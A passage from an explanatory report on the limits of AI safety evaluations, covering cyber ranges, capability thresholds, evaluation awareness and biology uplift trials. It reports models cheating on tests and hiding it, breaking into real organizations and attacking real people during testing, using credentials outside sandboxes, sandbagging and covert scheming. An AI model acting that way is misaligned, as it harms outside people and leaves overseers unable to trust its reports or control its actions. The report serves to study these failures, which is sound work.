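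Evaluators have to limit this help if they want to compare models over time. AISI usually allows 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, for each narrow task. It allows up to 100 million on its ranges, and thinks recent models would do better with more. The tighter limit makes old and new results comparable, but a determined attacker could get more from the model than those results show.

### What a success rate means

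To give its scores a baseline, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, when allowed 2.5 million tokens. This does not mean that the model works for 16 minutes, or that it could replace an expert for that long in an ordinary job.

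In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt, so the test had become too easy for AISI to measure its horizon properly.

If a model completes 50% of apprentice tasks on average, it may solve half of them every time or all of them half the time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios and solved nine of the ten at least once. The average measures how reliable the model is, but the number of scenarios it solved at least once may matter more to an attacker who can keep trying.

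*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has a similar example. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which the average alone does not show. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. This range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

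Ten attempts are also too few to compare models precisely. GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Finally, someone has to check how the model passed, because an automatic grader that looks only for the hidden text would count an answer obtained by cheating as a success. According to The Decoder, AISI found that every frontier model it examined had tried to cheat on cyber tests, in some cases by searching the internet for the answers.

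### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

A developer then compares the results with its capability thresholds. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It had rated its earlier models no higher than "High" for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September.

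A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new ways to break into both.

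Irregular's results are less clear-cut. On 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding. Irregular and OpenAI may have tested different targets, or meant different things by "hardened". The threshold also refers to "many" systems without giving a number, and OpenAI describes only two hardened targets. OpenAI could have reached the opposite verdict, so its rating is a judgement based on test results rather than a score.

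Another problem is that evaluators can misjudge how difficult a task will be for a model. Irregular assigned difficulty levels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The predictions were evidently poor for this model, perhaps because a task that is hard for a person is not necessarily hard for an AI.

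OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In the system card, the document developers publish about a new model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI (2026) calls Astra its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and at first limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers.

An outside body can check a developer's claims against its own results. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which could not have been in the model's training data. CAISI publishes its margins of error and describes most of its tests. AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is sensible but means that outsiders cannot repeat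 those tests.

### The Zero Energy test

The newest result, from 1 December 2026, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It describes a simulated company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. The model had to take control of the part of the network used for research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

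| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in 20. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

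The result's implications for real companies are less certain. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits: the network had automated protection but no security team to respond, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details.

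Other features of the test make the result more worrying. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools or a larger budget could improve the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. But he warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

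### What each kind of test can show

Developers and institutes combine several kinds of test because the cheap ones leave out much of what makes an attack difficult.

| Kind of test | Cost | Realism | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low, and quick to repeat | Low | What a model knows, and whether it knows more than earlier models |
| Automated agent task | Roughly $10 for a puzzle and $50 to $430 for a network, plus the cost of building the test | Moderate: real tools, but usually a simulated target | What a model can do alone |
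| Expert red-teaming | Hours or weeks of specialists' time | High if the target is real | Whether a skilled person can get past the safeguards or find abilities that standard tests miss |
| Controlled trial with people | High: volunteers, supervision and often months of work | Highest for questions about human misuse | Uplift, or how much better people do with the model than without it |

One example of a question set is the chemistry test that Scale AI built with the American institute, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts compiled 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or ill, and Scale keeps them private so that developers cannot train models on them. Models answer about half the questions correctly on average, and the best model answers about 67% correctly. Scale hopes the test will help show how much a novice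 gains from using a model, but nobody in the test tries to make anything, so it can at most suggest how large that gain is.

Agent tasks resemble real attacks more closely, and they may be enough to assess attacks that the model carries out alone. They are less informative about a criminal who uses the model as an assistant, because the person may misunderstand its advice or correct its mistakes. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Only a controlled trial with people can measure that directly, and the best-known trials are in biology.

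Red-teaming is flexible because an expert can follow up on anything surprising. This also makes it hard to repeat, and a failure to elicit a capability may reflect the expert's limits rather than the model's.

### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. This was one of several incidents in which models under test broke into real organizations. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

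Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had broken into three other organizations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to The Korea Times. Then, during an AISI cyber test, agents acted against real people outside the task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

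These incidents are poor measurements because nobody chose the targets in advance or counted the failed attempts, and the developers had switched off some of the guardrails. But they do show, contrary to one objection, that models can succeed against targets that evaluators did not build for them. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as TechInformed noted, but this was out of date within months.

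They also make low scores less reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test, yet it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. The unreleased model may have done the hardest parts, so the break-in does not prove that Sol could have done it alone.

The incidents were evidence about the models' propensity to attack as well as their capability, since nobody had asked them to attack those companies. OpenAI later built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the runs, while Astra did not try in any, although it is the more capable attacker.

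### Which disputes the cyber results have narrowed

Mythos Preview appeared in April, and GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish a full simulated attack. AISI took this as a sign that the gains in cyber skills were not limited to a single model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By late July, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had finished a full simulated attack.

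Evaluations also leave less room to argue about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI, using partly different tests, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. An estimate in months is easier to plan around than a claim that Chinese models are "close" or "far behind".

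Most importantly, it is no longer credible to say that AI can only assist a human hacker. Models have completed whole attacks alone in simulations, including one where no route had been deliberately built in for them to find, and have broken into real companies. People who doubted in 2025 that this would happen soon should have changed their minds.

The results are much less informative about how many successful attacks to expect. A model that can break into an unattended network may fail when people are watching, and Irregular found that Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, with success rates of 52% and 51%. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and no range yet measures whether attackers or defenders gain more. Amodei and LeCun disagree about whether the July break-ins came from misaligned models or badly designed sandboxes, and the scores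 don't settle this.

To close some of these gaps, AISI is developing ranges with active defences. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI also plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. That should show whether the Astra models can get into the network without the head start the set-up error gave them.

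## Why a low score can understate a model

A model that fails to break into a simulated network may lack the ability, but the evaluators may also have stopped it too early, left out a tool it needed or tested a version that refuses such requests. A success shows that the model has the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can therefore set a lower limit on a model's abilities but never an upper one.

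Likelihood ratios show how lopsided this is. Let d be the chance that a test brings out an ability if the model has it. A model without the ability will nearly always fail, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1 − d. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that the model has the ability should revise it as follows when the model fails:

| d | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Belief that the model has the ability |
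|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

Passing even a mediocre test is strong evidence that a model has the ability. Suppose a model with the ability passes 50% of the time (d = 50%), and a model without it passes 1% of the time through luck or cheating. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 98%.

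A failure could be good evidence too, if evaluators knew that d was high. Barnett and Thiergart object that evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have got the most out of a model. They think this matters less for misuse, where evaluators only need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Outdoing attackers is realistic when they are amateurs, but less so when they are states, or when anyone can download the model. A misaligned model acting on its own is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

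### Too little time and too few tools

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which in one test exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. With a better scaffold from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

Limits on computing power have become a larger problem with newer models. Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the results, because models got stuck or lost track of what they were doing. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points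 to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might score 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

Token limits affect time horizons just as much. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a task would take a person, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones" until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

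A fixed token limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon seemed to double every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would mean it doubled about every three months.

The 14-hour figure can only be approximate. AISI had estimated the longest task in its cyber suite at 12 hours, so the figure probably comes from extending a fitted curve beyond anything the models attempted. More tokens also don't always help. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing power is most useful where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. A low score is better evidence of a real limit if the model had stopped improving before its tokens ran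 out.

Sometimes a model fails before it reaches the part of the test that matters. Claude Mythos Preview at first could not complete "Cooling Tower", a test range for attacks on industrial equipment. The model had got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at such attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the range was solved by a version that came only about a month after the model's launch.

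### Refusals

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable blocks requests to write attack code and most biology research tasks, but approved organizations can use Mythos for both. An older model answers the requests Fable blocks, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone who tested Fable's hacking skills without noticing this would partly be scoring Opus 4.8.

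Evaluators also have to decide how to count refusals. In one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, and AISI excluded those runs from the success rate, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Counting them as failures would have cut the measured rate by nearly two-thirds, which would be misleading in a study of what the model itself can do. AISI had tested a version with its safeguards off, so switching them off evidently does not stop a model from refusing.

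### Models that recognize a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend, so it measures propensity rather than capability.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without letting that affect its behaviour. During a behavioural audit of a Claude model, Anthropic examined the model's internal states for signs of an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so readers can't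 tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

A model may well look worse in a test than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar cases from real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

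The result depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models that guessed its purpose correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions respected it only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook it for one. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. The test could therefore still help to rank models, even though their absolute scores were wrong.

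A model that recognizes a test is less of a problem when the test measures capability. Evaluators want the model to try its best on such a test, and a model that cannot write a working attack won't become able to by knowing it is being watched. Recognizing the test makes the score too low only if the model responds by holding back.

A propensity test works only if the model treats the situation as real. Good behaviour usually takes no special skill, so a model that recognizes the test can behave well, whatever it would do elsewhere. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, reports that Apollo concluded its tests of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment (Bengio, Kankanhalli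 and colleagues, 2026).

This makes apparent improvements hard to interpret. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Better training could explain the drop, but Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognized the tests.

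Bad behaviour is more informative, even when the model believes nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's cyber tests. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's study is a reason to doubt estimates of how often a model would misbehave in real use, but it doesn't justify ignoring misbehaviour.

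### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a capability test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model might hold back to improve its chances of release, to reduce monitoring, or because a person told it to.

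OpenAI and Apollo measured a broader category of behaviour, "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's o3 did this 13% of the time, and 0.4% after training designed to prevent it. The tests simulated situations in which a model might scheme, so 13% is not an estimate for ordinary use. OpenAI also warned that the drop might partly reflect the model becoming better at recognizing tests.

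Sandbagging is much easier to suspect than to prove. When GPT-6.2 Astra's results slipped slightly on some biology tests, the commentator thezvi worried in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* about evaluation awareness and possible sandbagging. But small declines are common. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. That finding may not carry over to biology, but evaluators should rule out an ordinary decline between versions before they call a small drop deliberate.

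### Faults that inflate or blur a score

Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, and OpenAI suspected that they had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test also uses software flaws that are already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 flaws in that test, but some of that score could reflect memory unless all the flaws became public after the model's training.

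A test can reward recall even without a leak. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite research in which models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. A model that has read far more papers than any expert has an advantage at this, but carrying out a protocol also takes practical skill.

The cheating that AISI found in its cyber tests can also raise scores. AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and the stronger models were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Undetected cheating could therefore rank models in the wrong order. Asking the models whether they had cheated was a poor check, because they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Some forms of cheating are still evidence of ability, though, because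 a model that breaks into the grading system has shown some hacking skill even if it hasn't solved the task.

Saturation instead makes a result less precise. A test is saturated when the best models nearly always pass it, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did with AISI's longest narrow tasks. AISI could set a fairly firm lower limit on their time horizons, but its upper error bars were very large. Larger token budgets make this worse. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the token cap, success rates would rise so high that AISI could no longer calculate horizons reliably. Better elicitation therefore saturates tests sooner, so evaluators have to keep building harder ones.

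Comparisons between models can also be misleading. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, some of whom pointed out that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That argument is fair if the models scored well below the maximum, but two models that both score close to it could differ greatly in ability.

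### How far the remedies work

To get around refusals, a developer can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the safeguards that make it refuse. Outside evaluators depend on the developer to provide this version.

Evaluators can also train the model on examples of the dangerous task before they test it. If the model was holding back, or had never practised the task, the training may bring out the ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the examples, as with known software flaws. It fails for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, because nobody can write the examples. Extra training can also add abilities that the released model does not have. This matters less for an open-weight model, because an attacker could do the same training.

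A single run is affordable even with a large token budget. At 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations become expensive because they run many tasks many times, and because each further gain requires doubling the budget. To choose a budget, Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model solve harder tasks.

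Evaluation awareness is harder to remove. OpenAI builds some tests from real conversations, with identifying details removed, and uses a second model to simulate the software tools' responses. But inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the conversation is a test, and an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

A margin of error accounts for only some of these faults. AISI calculates its margins by resampling its tasks and runs 1,000 times, and publishes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This range reflects luck in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not the error from a poor scaffold or a model that recognized the test, which can shift every run in the same direction. More runs would narrow the published margin but would not reduce that error.

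The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, says current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Bengio and colleagues add that the worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to show that GPT-4o had become so eager to please that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

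More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. American and Chinese scientists have therefore agreed on a limit of the evidence that their governments have not yet discussed in detail.

The words "not yet" suggest that evaluations could improve, whereas Barnett and Thiergart consider the limit fundamental to any method that only observes behaviour. They are probably right that no such test could prove a model harmless. But many decisions don't require proof, and evaluators may be able to show that a model is unlikely to help amateurs with a particular attack on a particular budget.

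### How each side can discount a result

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to rapid technological change. Tests with errors of unknown size make agreement even harder, because each side can discount a result it doesn't like.

Suppose a model fails a test of a dangerous ability. A worried person who thinks the test had only a 20% chance of bringing the ability out will lower the odds that the model has it by a fifth. A sceptic who thinks the chance was 95% will divide the odds by 20. If the model passes, the sceptic can point to leaks and cheating. With the mediocre test described earlier, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 50 if a model without the ability would pass 1% of the time, but only 2 if it would pass 25% of the time. Neither person is unreasonable, since evaluators have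 encountered leaks, cheating and tests that failed to bring out an ability.

Evaluators can make scores easier to interpret by publishing two estimates with each one: how likely the test was to miss an ability the model has, and how likely a model without that ability was to pass. Readers also need enough detail to check these estimates. Bengio and colleagues want evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the result to a risk. AISI adds the limits on tokens, time and cost, which evaluators do not yet report consistently.

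Hsu and Arnesen's study shows that comparing behaviour in a test with behaviour in real use is one way to estimate the error for propensity. Evaluators can't do this for dangerous capabilities without waiting for real attacks, but they can count how often a better scaffold or a larger budget turns a failure into a success. AISI's 8% is an estimate of this kind, because a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed those tasks. It is a minimum, since it leaves out anything the models could have done with more than 50 million tokens.

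## Biology trials and the forecasts experts made before them

Rosenberg and colleagues could only ask people how they would react to future results. In biology, researchers have since collected numerical forecasts from experts and superforecasters before two real results came in: a model's score on a written virology test, and the outcome of a laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners make a virus. This is the closest anyone has come to trying out Belfield's proposal.

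### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

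SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built the test from 322 questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out every true one. Experts averaged 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not ask an AI or a colleague.

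The specialists' score looks low partly because they get credit for a question only if they judge every statement in it correctly. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get all five statements in a question right only about 22% of the time (0.74<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.22).

Most participants in the forecasting study did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. It probably also performed strongly on long written questions about biological threats, another ability the study asked about.

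Given their forecasts, the experts should have found this surprising. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI passes the test, can give AI at most a 20% chance of passing by early 2026, since 20% of 1.5% is already the full 0.3%. Once o3 had passed, anyone who held those figures should have raised their estimate to 1.5%.

There is little sign that experts did so. Later in 2025 the institute surveyed a different panel of 77 experts and superforecasters about a slightly broader disaster, which also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. Comparing two panels is a rough check, and the low figure may be reasonable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards during 2025 and the first panel thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median expert on that panel put the risk at 1.25%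 if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

The 1.25% figure is also odd because it is lower than the 1.5% the experts gave if a model scored highly on a written test, although half of all non-experts being able to make influenza sounds far more dangerous. The medians are imprecise and the difference is small. But the experts seem to have assumed that a model able to answer the questions could also enable people to complete the work, which the second study tested.

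### The Active Site trial

Active Site, another nonprofit in Cambridge, ran an experiment that could test LeCun's claim that language models give no meaningful help with biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use AI and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet.

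The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI before anyone knew who would get it. Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out what the equipment did and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

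Three of the five tasks made up the "core" of the process for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the laboratory work ended, but before it knew who had been in which group.

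Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
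| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells comes close, and it is significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Those with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. With so many comparisons, one favourable result is weak evidence on its own, but the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. These steps are not independent, because someone who gets far in a task also counts as ahead at every earlier step.

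### What the trial could and could not detect

So few participants completed the core tasks that luck in one or two cases could have reversed the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. They calculate that, with the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the true success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

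Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They chose this analysis after the low success rates had become clear, so its results are more of a best guess than a test. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a moderate reduction in the chance of success, no effect and a large increase, although the estimated probability that AI helps at least somewhat is about 85%. For the three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32.

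The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer people out of 77 succeeding would have been about one in a million. LeCun's claim therefore held up fairly well for novices using mid-2025 models, but the trial cannot distinguish "no meaningful help" from a modest advantage.

The trial also tested only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that the virus was simpler than influenza and that nobody had to work out how to spread it. These omissions suggest that the success rates overstate what novices could do without a laboratory equipped for them.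 But Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, because a real attacker might have better tools, more practice with AI or more than eight weeks.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before publication. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would perform and greatly overestimated how much AI would help them.

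| Who forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists did worst despite knowing the most about laboratory work, but caution that the groups were small and the differences between them were noisy.

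That verdict is about the success rates themselves. The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a novice. But their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.33, while the superforecasters' medians imply that the rate would double. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.32 for the core tasks. The virologists may therefore have been the best of the three groups at forecasting how much AI would help, which matters more for this dispute.

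In the two forecasting studies, experts erred in opposite directions. They expected AI to take more than five years to match a top team on the written test, but it took months. They then expected AI to more than double beginners' success in the laboratory, but it made no detectable difference. People who had responded to the first error by becoming more worried would have been more likely to make the second.

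### How the result changed their estimates of risk

The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

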